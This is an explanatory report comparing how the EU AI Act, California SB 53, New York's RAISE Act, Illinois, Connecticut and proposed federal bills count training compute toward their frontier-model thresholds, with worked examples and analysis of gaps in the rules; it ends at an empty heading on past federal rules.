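# How Training-Compute Counts Differ Between EU, US Federal and US State Rules, and Whether They Can Be Harmonized

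## What is training compute, and why do laws measure it?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States use it to identify the models that need the closest oversight. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York set theirs at 10^26. But the legal texts do not require developers to count the same operations, and they leave some choice in how to estimate them. One finished model can therefore have several lawful totals. The choice among them matters only if they fall on different sides of a law's threshold, because it then determines whether the law applies to the model.

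### Operations and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. Most AI training uses these numbers. The EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations, while the American texts refer to "integer or floating-point operations", which would also cover whole-number arithmetic if developers switched to it.

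Chip speed, measured in operations per second, is different from training compute, which is a total number of operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that analogy, chip speed is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that pace, one chip would take about a thousand years to reach the EU threshold, and ten thousand chips would take a little over five weeks.

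People often confuse total operations with operations per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the unit for these laws' thresholds as operations "per second", although all the thresholds are totals. The 2023 US executive order on AI adds to the confusion because it set both a total for models and a per-second capacity for the computing clusters that could train them.

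### Where the operations go

Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the computer calculates how far off they were and adjusts every parameter slightly. Developers now repeat this over trillions of tokens.

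Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as example dialogues or solved problems. Each token takes the same number of operations, but there are fewer tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task. A scoring procedure, such as another model trained on human preferences or a program that checks whether a sum is right, rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the highly rated ones more likely. Generating and scoring the attempts takes operations, as does adjusting the parameters. Generation can account for a large share of the total because the model may try one problem many times. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training.

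Two further activities involve a second model. In synthetic data generation, one model generates material that developers will use to train another. All the operations in this step go into running the first model, before the new one is trained. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Producing those outputs takes operations, training the student on them takes more, and the teacher also had its own earlier training run.

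Developers also do test runs and abandon some runs before they finish. After release, the model performs more operations each time a user sends it a request. Over the life of a popular model, these can add up to many times the training total, but they are not part of its training.

Published estimates mostly count only the final pre-training run, because fine-tuning used to add little compute. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as many operations as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Those figures date from before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning on models that reason at length.

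### Six operations per parameter per token

As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a run's total compute is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

In the forward pass, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. Once the model has made its prediction, the computer works backwards from the error and does two calculations for each parameter. It multiplies the error by the parameter and adds the result to a sum, to find out how much of the error to pass back to earlier parts of the model. It also multiplies the error by the original incoming number and adds the result to a tally, to find out how the parameter should change. Each of these calculations takes 2 operations, so the backward pass adds 4.

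Under the rule, training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20, operations. One A100 running at full speed would take about four and a half days to do this. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on roughly 17 trillion tokens would reach 10^25 operations.

The rule is an approximation. It leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation should include only those parameters.

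Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, instead of the 6 needed for training, because there is no backward pass. These operations can still add up in distillation and synthetic data, where a student model is trained on a teacher model's output. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, generating each token takes 20 operations per student parameter, while training the student on that token once takes only 6. If a law counts the teacher's operations, the student's total for that material is more than four times as high.

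### Why legislators chose a count of operations

Legislators want to regulate models that could cause large-scale harm, and they need a test that developers can apply before a model is finished. Most of the obvious measures are not available that early. A model's abilities can't be tested until it exists, and its number of users is known only after release. Risk is even harder to estimate. A developer can estimate training compute early because it has to choose the number of parameters and the amount of data before renting or reserving chips. Heim and Koessler base much of their argument on this point.

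Compute is also loosely linked to what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls fairly regularly as training compute rises, a pattern they call scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less smoothly, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Both limits are a serious problem if compute is meant to measure danger, but they matter less if a regulator only uses it to decide which models to look at first.

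Cost is the more political reason. Very large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without the law having to list them as exceptions. California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute had also cost at least $100 million. Developers already track their chip use, and the companies that rent out the chips can confirm the amounts without seeing how the model works.

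Heim and Koessler add that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker model. This holds only if the law counts the operations that make the model capable. Otherwise, a developer could move work from a counted stage to an uncounted one, stay below the threshold, and keep most of the capability.

Even supporters of compute thresholds favor a limited role for them. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a California working group that the thresholds are "an excellent initial filter" and recommended capability tests alongside them. Heim and Koessler think compute should trigger notification and closer study, but should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take.

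Training compute is a popular measure because it can be counted, but there is no agreed standard for counting it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this but do not think the finer details are critical, because the compute used in the largest pre-training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold disagreement over a model's total equals six months of growth. Their argument is reasonable if each new generation of models far exceeds the threshold, but it is little help to a company whose model is close to it. They did consider the treatment of post-training compute important and recommended excluding it, whereas EU legislators had already chosen to include it.

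### The instruments and their thresholds

The first compute threshold to take legal effect came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but CSIS traces the 10^26 threshold in most later state bills to it. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) compares the EU, California and New York thresholds, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) gives the threshold for the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill.

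| Instrument | Threshold (operations) | Legal effect above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | In force since August 2024; these duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The model is a "frontier model"; developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
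| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same revenue test and a similar framework duty; incident reports within 72 hours | Law since December 2025, with amendments of March 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Developers had to notify the government, report on security and share safety test results | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | Public report on each new model; safety frameworks and audits for larger developers | House bill of July 2026; not law |

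The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a much lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" and that its provider therefore owes some basic documentation. CSIS gives January 2027 as the starting date for SB 53, but the governor signed it in September 2025, and under California's ordinary rule for new statutes it took effect in January 2026.

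Illinois has joined the two other states with SB 315, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. The law firm considers the three state laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice.

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. It was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that no AI bill from that summer's committee work had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors aim to replace the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would let a Commerce Department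 official raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A separate Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further by requiring developers above its own compute threshold to go through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

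### Three sources of divergence

Scope is the set of development stages whose operations count toward the total. Recital 111 of the EU Act, an explanatory passage in the preamble, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The FRONTIER Act lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other substantial modification", but does not mention producing data.

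Cumulation is the question of whether operations already used to train one model also count toward another. Few developers train every model from scratch. A company that trains last year's model further has to know whether last year's operations count again, and a company that distils a student model from a teacher model has to know whether the teacher's original training counts too.

The estimation method is the procedure that turns records into a number. Different methods can produce different totals even when scope and cumulation are identical. The small model described above needed 1.2 × 10^20 operations by the rule of 6. If its chip ran at 40% of its peak speed and training took eleven days, multiplying the peak speed by the training time would give 3 × 10^20 operations, two and a half times as many.

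The tenfold gap between the EU threshold and the American ones is separate from the differences in counting. A model with 3 × 10^25 operations under every possible count is above the EU threshold and below the American ones, and agreeing on how to count would not change that. Conversely, if governments adopted a single threshold but kept different counting rules, a model near it might still fall under one law and not another, because only one counted the teacher model's computation.

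## What must a developer count under EU law?

The EU's counting rule appears in one phrase of the AI Act, one sentence of the Act's preamble and a short annex to European Commission guidelines. Only the phrase is binding, and it gives the least detail.

### The Act and its preamble

Article 3(67) of the Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value without calculating anything. Engineers normally leave assignments out of their counts, and the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token excludes them too. Read literally, the definition would also count every time a chip copies or stores a floating-point number. The Commission evidently does not read it that way, since its own worked examples use the rule of 6.

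Under Article 51(2), the presumption of systemic risk applies once the "cumulative amount of computation used" for a model's training exceeds 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut this by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Act does not define "cumulative".

Recital 111 partly defines the total, which includes compute for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital introduces pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning with the words "such as", so other activities can count too.

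"Prior to deployment" is harder to apply because companies keep training their models after release. The count could stop at the first release, or it could resume for each updated version, since each one is also deployed. The Commission leans towards a continuing count. It treats whatever a company does to its model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects the company to monitor compute throughout.

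### What force the recital and the guidelines have

A recital explains a law but does not create duties. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. That limit matters little here because Article 51(2) does not define "cumulative", and Recital 111 helps explain the term without contradicting the article. A court would probably rely on the recital, and a developer would struggle to argue that synthetic data generation never counts.

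The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have less authority. The Commission acknowledges in them that they do not bind developers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and no other body enforces this part of the Act. Its enforcement powers, including the power to fine, began on 2 August 2026, according to its overview page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

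A developer may therefore count differently from the guidelines, but it would have to defend its method to the Commission and perhaps in court. Following the guidelines is safer. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court held that the Commission cannot depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment.

### The general test and the exclusions

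As a general rule, the Commission says developers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", including any that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The annex does not attempt a complete list of what counts, because training methods change too quickly.

The point about parameter updates settles most ordinary cases. Pre-training, fine-tuning and training a model to refuse dangerous requests all change the parameters, so they all count. A developer could argue from the recital that refusal training is not "intended to enhance" capabilities, but the Commission's wording rules this out.

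The annex also gives examples of compute that developers "need not" include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), if they serve only to diagnose;
- work that improves the model only through lessons that people learn, such as exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data;
- training the parent model, or teacher, in distillation;
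- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning;
- recomputing activations to save memory.

Activations are intermediate results used in the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so some developers discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, so the chips perform a third more operations for the same training.

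Under the guidelines, developers "need not" count the compute used for their reward models or evaluations, but they may. A company that counts it will report a higher total than one that leaves it out.

The exclusion for lessons learned covers most abandoned runs and small test runs, which teach engineers something but leave nothing in the final parameters. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a program that runs thousands of short trainings and automatically picks the best settings. A developer could exclude this compute because only a choice of settings passes into the final model, while the Commission could include it because no human learned anything. That stricter reading would cover more research as AI agents run more of the experiments.

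The EU also has a second, narrower count. For a model that does not pose systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which excludes the generation of synthetic data. This count is used for the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

### Synthetic data

For the 10^25 threshold, developers should count the forward passes that generated any private synthetic data, including those for samples they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

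Generating synthetic data can take more computation than training on it. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps 1 trillion of them to train a new model of the same size. At 2 operations per parameter per token, generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. Training on the tokens the developer keeps, at 6 operations per parameter per token, takes 6 × 10^23.

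A developer must count the compute used to generate samples it later discards, but not the compute used in failed data-generation experiments. The annex gives no way to tell these apart when a developer keeps very little of the data. If a developer uses only 1% of a batch, it may have been very selective, or the experiment may have mostly failed.

The exemption for public data has a larger gap. The Commission exempts this data because developers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic data from other public material. That reason does not apply to a company that generated the data itself, but the exemption does not exclude such companies. Taken literally, it would let a developer publish its synthetic dataset and leave the compute used to generate it out of its total. If the stated reason limits the exemption, the developer would still have to count that compute. The annex also does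 not specify when the data has to be public.

It is similarly unclear whether a company must count the compute a model used to write text for customers if the company later trains on that text. The forward passes generated private training data, which suggests that they count. But the company ran them to serve customers, and the recital refers to activities intended to enhance the model.

In an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) propose counting generated data only if it depends on the current state of the model in training. They would exclude datasets that developers could reuse for other models. The Commission instead distinguishes between private and public data. This fits the recital better, because the recital refers to synthetic data generation without limiting it to data made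 for a particular model.

### Reinforcement learning

The annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but its other rules cover most of the computation involved. A model's attempts at a task are private data that it generates for its own training, so the forward passes that produce them count, even when the attempts score badly. These passes also count under the general test.

These forward passes can take far more compute than the training steps. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. Erben and colleagues would count all of this compute, more than 99% of which went into generating moves.

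It is less clear whether a developer must count the compute used to score the attempts. The Commission excludes compute used to train a reward model but does not mention compute used to run one. Running it helps improve the main model, so this compute probably counts under the general test. A developer could argue that scoring is part of the reward model's compute and does not itself update any parameters. The same question arises when a developer runs a model over trillions of tokens to select good training text.

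The annex's rules also conflict when a value function, which predicts how well an attempt will turn out, shares parameters with the main model. The annex excludes compute used to train an auxiliary model, even if it "coincides with the concerned model", but includes all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Training the shared parameters fits both descriptions. Including it seems the better reading, because those updates remain in the finished model.

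### Merged, distilled and quantized models

When a developer merges models by averaging their parameters, or starts a new training run from an existing model's parameters, the Commission counts the compute used to train the reused parameters. Merging a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and one trained with 7 × 10^24 therefore gives a total of at least 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the merged model above the threshold even though both originals were below it.

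Erben and colleagues warn that merging two models can add their compute together without a proportional gain in capabilities. They also note that some companies routinely merge parallel branches of one training run. Suppose two branches share 6 × 10^24 operations of pre-training, and each then adds 10^24. The developer has performed 8 × 10^24 operations, but adding the branches' separate totals would give 1.4 × 10^25. The annex does not address this case. Counting the shared pre-training once makes more sense, because the Act refers to computation "used", and the developer used that computation only once.

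In distillation, a developer must count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the student learns from text the teacher generated, that text is synthetic data, and the usual rule applies. A student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The annex does not mention these probabilities, but producing them contributes to the student's capabilities, and Erben and colleagues would count the compute this takes.

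Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The quantized model still derives from the original parameters, so the original training should count in full.

The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines on distillation differently. Its post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, treats the original model's compute as counting for distilled as well as quantized versions. One passage in the guidelines supports this reading. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from another, and treats everything a company develops after its large pre-training run as the same model.

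Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations and distils it into a student whose own total, including the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, is 3 × 10^24. If the student is a version of the teacher, it is legally classified as posing systemic risk, and the company owes the same duties for it. If it is a separate model, it is well below the threshold. The annex supports treating it as separate, at least if the student started with fresh parameters. If such a student counted as a version of the teacher, excluding the teacher's training from its total would do very little for companies that distil their own models. But the guidelines do not resolve the conflict, and the answer could determine the status of many smaller commercial models.

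### When a company modifies another company's model

Later development counts as part of the same model only if the original developer or someone working on its behalf does it. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version, with its own legal duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

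If the original model used 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A company that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24 operations is well below that, so it does not become a provider.

Sometimes the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a fixed line:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of 10^25, if the original model poses systemic risk;
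- about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, a third of 10^23, if it does not.

In the example, the same 5 × 10^24 operations would now make the company a provider. The substitute is nearly always stricter than the real threshold, because models that pose systemic risk usually exceed 10^25 operations in total and other general-purpose models usually exceed 10^23. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the real threshold is 10^24, thirty times the substitute. Companies therefore have good reason to ask for the original model's total or work it out from published parameter and token counts.

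It can also be unclear who counts as the modifier, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model on the original developer's servers. The Commission decides this case by case and considers who controls the parameters.

The one-third test compares the modification with the original but does not add them together, which leaves a gap when the original model is just below the threshold. Suppose the original model used 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification is only 22% of the original. Under the guidelines, the second company is not a provider, and the original developer's model never reached the threshold. Nobody has systemic-risk duties for the modified model unless the Commission designates it. A court might disagree, because the Act itself contains no one-third test. The gap exists only if the original total was between 7.5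 × 10^24 and 10^25, since adding a third to a smaller total does not reach the threshold.

If the second company instead adds 4 × 10^24 operations, it becomes a provider. Under the annex's rule on reused parameters, its model then appears to total 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission states this result explicitly only for original models that already posed systemic risk, so a modifier could argue that its duties cover only the modification. The guidelines also do not address a chain of companies that each stay below the one-third threshold.

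### What changed between the draft and the final guidelines

The Commission's AI Office consulted on a working paper in April and May 2025, three months before the final text. That paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), differed from the final text on most of the points above.

| Question | Working paper, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
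| General-purpose model | More than 10^22 operations; generates text or images | More than 10^23; generates language, or images or video from text |
| General test | Training and activities that feed directly into it, but nothing before the large pre-training run | All compute that contributes to capabilities, with a list of exclusions |
| Synthetic data | Counts; developers may use reasonable estimates if precise figures are impractical to obtain | Private data counts, including discarded samples; public data does not |
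| Teachers and reward models | No specific rule | Their own training does not count |
| Combined models | Training of the original models counts, including in a "mixture of experts" | Training behind merged or reused parameters counts; no mention of mixtures of experts |
| Modification by another company | Fixed lines of about 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^24; also a combined total above 10^25 | A third of the original's compute, with fixed lines only as substitutes |
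| Modification by the same company | Can create a new model above the same fixed lines | Remains the same model |
| Permitted error | 5% | 30% |

Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the training-compute threshold for general-purpose models rose tenfold. The Commission explains that several models used to set the lower threshold came from academic or non-profit research and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

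Modifications to large models would reach a fixed threshold more easily, because training compute rises with the number of parameters. But when the Commission switched to a relative threshold, it also dropped the rule on combined totals, which would have closed the gap just below 10^25, at least if the modifier knew or could reasonably have known the original total.

The reference to mixtures of experts had been confusing because developers usually train all the parts of such a model together in one run, even though the model uses only some of them for each token. There are therefore no separate original models whose compute could be added up.

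### Revisions in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, postponed several deadlines for high-risk AI systems, among other changes, but did not change the compute threshold. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25 and marks no amendment to Article 51. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Omnibus, also lists no change to the threshold. The Commission can change it separately, and Erben and colleagues had recommended 10^26 because they thought 10^25 captured too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

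The guidelines also appear to be unchanged. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the official publication page, gives the date as 18 July 2025, and the Commission's overview page had no announcement of a revision as of April 2026. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, which could suggest a new edition, but the 10^23 threshold it describes is the one in the July 2025 text.

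## What must a developer count under US state and federal rules?

American developers have much less text to work from than European ones. California wrote one sentence on which operations to count. New York and Illinois copied it, and Connecticut adapted it. Three federal texts from 2023 to 2025 set compute thresholds, but none binds developers today.

### California's counting rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its counting rule in the definition of a "frontier model", which is a foundation model (a broadly trained model that suits many tasks) whose training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The statute has no other rules on how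 to count.

Post-training compute therefore counts. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

The word "include" probably makes the list a minimum. In *People v. Western Air Lines* (1954), California's Supreme Court held that a definition "including" certain things is not necessarily limited to them. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally. But a regulator could add only computing used to train the model in question. Abandoned runs and small experiments are hard to include, because SB 53 refers to a single original run and an abandoned run trained a model that nobody kept.

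"Material" is undefined, so it is unclear whether all fine-tuning counts or only fine-tuning that materially changes the model. One small update adds little to the total, but a developer that updates its model every week could exclude a lot of compute under the narrower reading. The wording slightly favors the broader reading, since "other material modifications" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves material.

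California's law also sets no cutoff at release, whereas the EU recital refers to activities before deployment. Suppose a model has used 9.7 × 10^25 operations at release and its developer adds 10^24 a month. The model crosses California's threshold in the fourth month. The law may apply earlier, because it also covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough computing to cross the threshold.

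SB 53 does not define an operation either. AI chips usually do a multiplication and an addition as one combined instruction, which engineers count as two operations. A developer that counted instructions instead could report 8 × 10^25 for a model that used 1.6 × 10^26 operations under the usual convention. That would be a weak position because the convention is so settled, but the statute does not explicitly rule it out.

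### Synthetic data and distillation

SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are part of the technique, so the computing that generates them most likely counts. It is less clear whether the computing counts when a developer generates examples, saves them and fine-tunes on them later. California counts computing "for" fine-tuning, and a regulator could argue that this includes producing the examples. The developer could reply that it was making a dataset, which it might use for several models or for none.

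Suppose pre-training took 9 × 10^25 operations. The developer then uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations to have the model attempt a large set of problems, and another 10^24 to train it on the results. If this happens in a reinforcement learning loop, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the model is above the threshold. If the developer instead saves the best attempts and fine-tunes the model on them, it can argue that generating the attempts doesn't count and the total is 9.1 × 10^25. The computation is the same in both cases, and the finished models might be hard to tell apart. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data either way.

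The argument for counting compute is weakest when an older model writes material for a new model's pre-training. That work comes before the original run, and people don't ordinarily call data preparation part of a training run. The rules therefore seem better read as excluding this compute, though a company just below the threshold would take a risk by relying on that reading.

Distillation raises the same question about the teacher's outputs, and also whether the teacher's own training counts. A student that starts with fresh parameters is a new model, so its total should exclude the teacher's training. But some developers make a student by deleting parts of the teacher and retraining what remains. That looks like a material modification of a preceding foundation model, in which case the teacher's original training run counts.

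A student model's compute count can depend heavily on how it was made. If the teacher took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and training the student took 5 × 10^24, a student cut down from the teacher has a total of 1.55 × 10^26, while one built from scratch has 5 × 10^24, or somewhat more if generating the teacher's outputs counts.

### A base model from another company

SB 53 defines the model and the developer separately, which matters when one company builds on another's work. A frontier model is one whose training exceeded 10^26 operations, regardless of who performed them. A frontier developer is someone who trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing on it.

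If a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24, the result appears to be a frontier model. But the start-up is not a frontier developer, because it used only 10^24 operations itself. A regulator could object that the developer definition refers back to the model definition, which counts the original run. The start-up would have a good answer, because the developer definition also refers to what the person has used.

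Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models. New York's definitions match California's on this point. The law firm's list does not settle whether the same conclusion applies to a company that changes a model's parameters, as the start-up does.

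This leaves a gap just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model is above 10^26 but neither company has used that much. It is then a frontier model without a frontier developer, so nobody owes any duties for it. The EU guidelines have a similar gap below 10^25, but the Commission can designate the model anyway, a power that SB 53 gives to no California official.

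Companies under common ownership could try the same thing, with one subsidiary doing the pre-training and another the reinforcement learning. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together for its $500 million test but has no such rule for compute. A court might well disregard the split, especially if the parent company "initiated the training" of the whole model.

California's vetoed SB 1047 included a separate rule for modifications. It would have covered anyone who fine-tuned an already covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *SB 1047*, a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The start-up would have known that it was far below the threshold. But the rule would not have closed the gap, since the original model in that case was never covered.

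### Who can interpret SB 53

No California agency has clear authority to issue binding counting rules. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General use regulations to change which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Instead, they gave the state's Department of Technology the job of recommending changes to the definitions.

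The committee's analysis is little help as legislative history because its list of definitions gives the 10^26 figure but leaves out the sentence on later training. SB 53 also sets no estimation method or permitted margin of error, while the Commission allows 30%. A developer has to choose a method and be ready to defend it if the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under the act, disagrees.

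### New York before and after the amendment

New York first passed a different test. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model had to exceed 10^26 "computational operations" and have a compute cost above $100 million. The bill did not list the stages that counted toward the operations, but it limited the cost to "the final training run", priced at average published cloud rates when training began.

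The operations and cost halves of the test could therefore cover different work. A developer might have had to count reinforcement learning toward the operations, because it is a form of training, while leaving it out of the cost. "Final" was also unclear. It probably meant the run that produced the model rather than an experiment, but it could literally mean whichever stage came last.

A cost test also depends on market prices, so cheaper chips would have taken models out of the law without any change in what they could do. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. It would need about 69 million hours to reach 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that training costs $139 million and the model is covered, but at $1.40 an hour it costs $97 million and the model is not covered.

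In New York, a smaller model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. At $2 an hour, that buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations on the same chip, less than a twentieth of the main threshold. The larger model's operations were not added to the smaller model's total.

The distillation test covered a model only if its teacher met the 10^26 test itself, so a student of a student was not covered on this basis. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A small company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model but would not have had these duties.

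Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the original article and moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after signing, about a week before the amendment was signed, so the old definitions may have been in force for a few days.

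New York's new text repeats California's counting sentence almost word for word. It drops the cost and distillation tests, and the open questions about SB 53 now apply in New York too. Developers in New York can also argue that a court should hesitate to read a distillation rule back into the law, because the legislature had an express rule for student models and repealed it. This argument is good but not conclusive, since lawmakers replaced the whole article to bring it close to California's and may not have taken any view on distillation in particular.

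New York's act differs from California's SB 53 in two ways that could affect the count. New York defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that deliberately split a training run between them could count as one developer. SB 53's definitions have no equivalent. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services and authorized it to adopt rules to implement the act, while California has no comparable regulator. The office could specify how to treat synthetic data or which estimation method to use, as long as its rules stayed within the statute.

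### Illinois and Connecticut

At least two more states enacted compute thresholds in 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same 10^26 threshold as California's law and the same sentence on what compute to count. Davis Wright Tremaine says the enacted definitions closely track those in California and New York.

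The Illinois bill defines a developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and it omits California's words about what that person has used or intends to use. The start-up that fine-tuned a large downloaded model is outside the law, as in California, if the phrase refers to the person's own training, but inside it if the phrase refers to the model's whole training history. Illinois probably didn't intend to regulate every company that fine-tunes a large open model, so the California reading is more sensible, though the bill's wording leaves more room for argument than California's.

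Connecticut's threshold has applied since October 1, 2026, earlier than those in New York and Illinois. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses it for a narrower purpose, to protect employees who report catastrophic risks. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* notes that the act includes the threshold in its definition of a "frontier developer" and does not define a frontier model separately.

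Connecticut's wording is clearer about whether another company's base model counts. It defines a developer as a person who trains a foundation model and "in doing so, uses, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. The total includes original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that "such person" makes, so another company's pre-training is hard to fit into the definition. Connecticut also refers to "original training" where California refers to "the original training run", which would make it somewhat easier to count a model built in several runs. The treatment of synthetic data, teacher models and estimation methods is as unclear as it is in California.

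### Past federal rules

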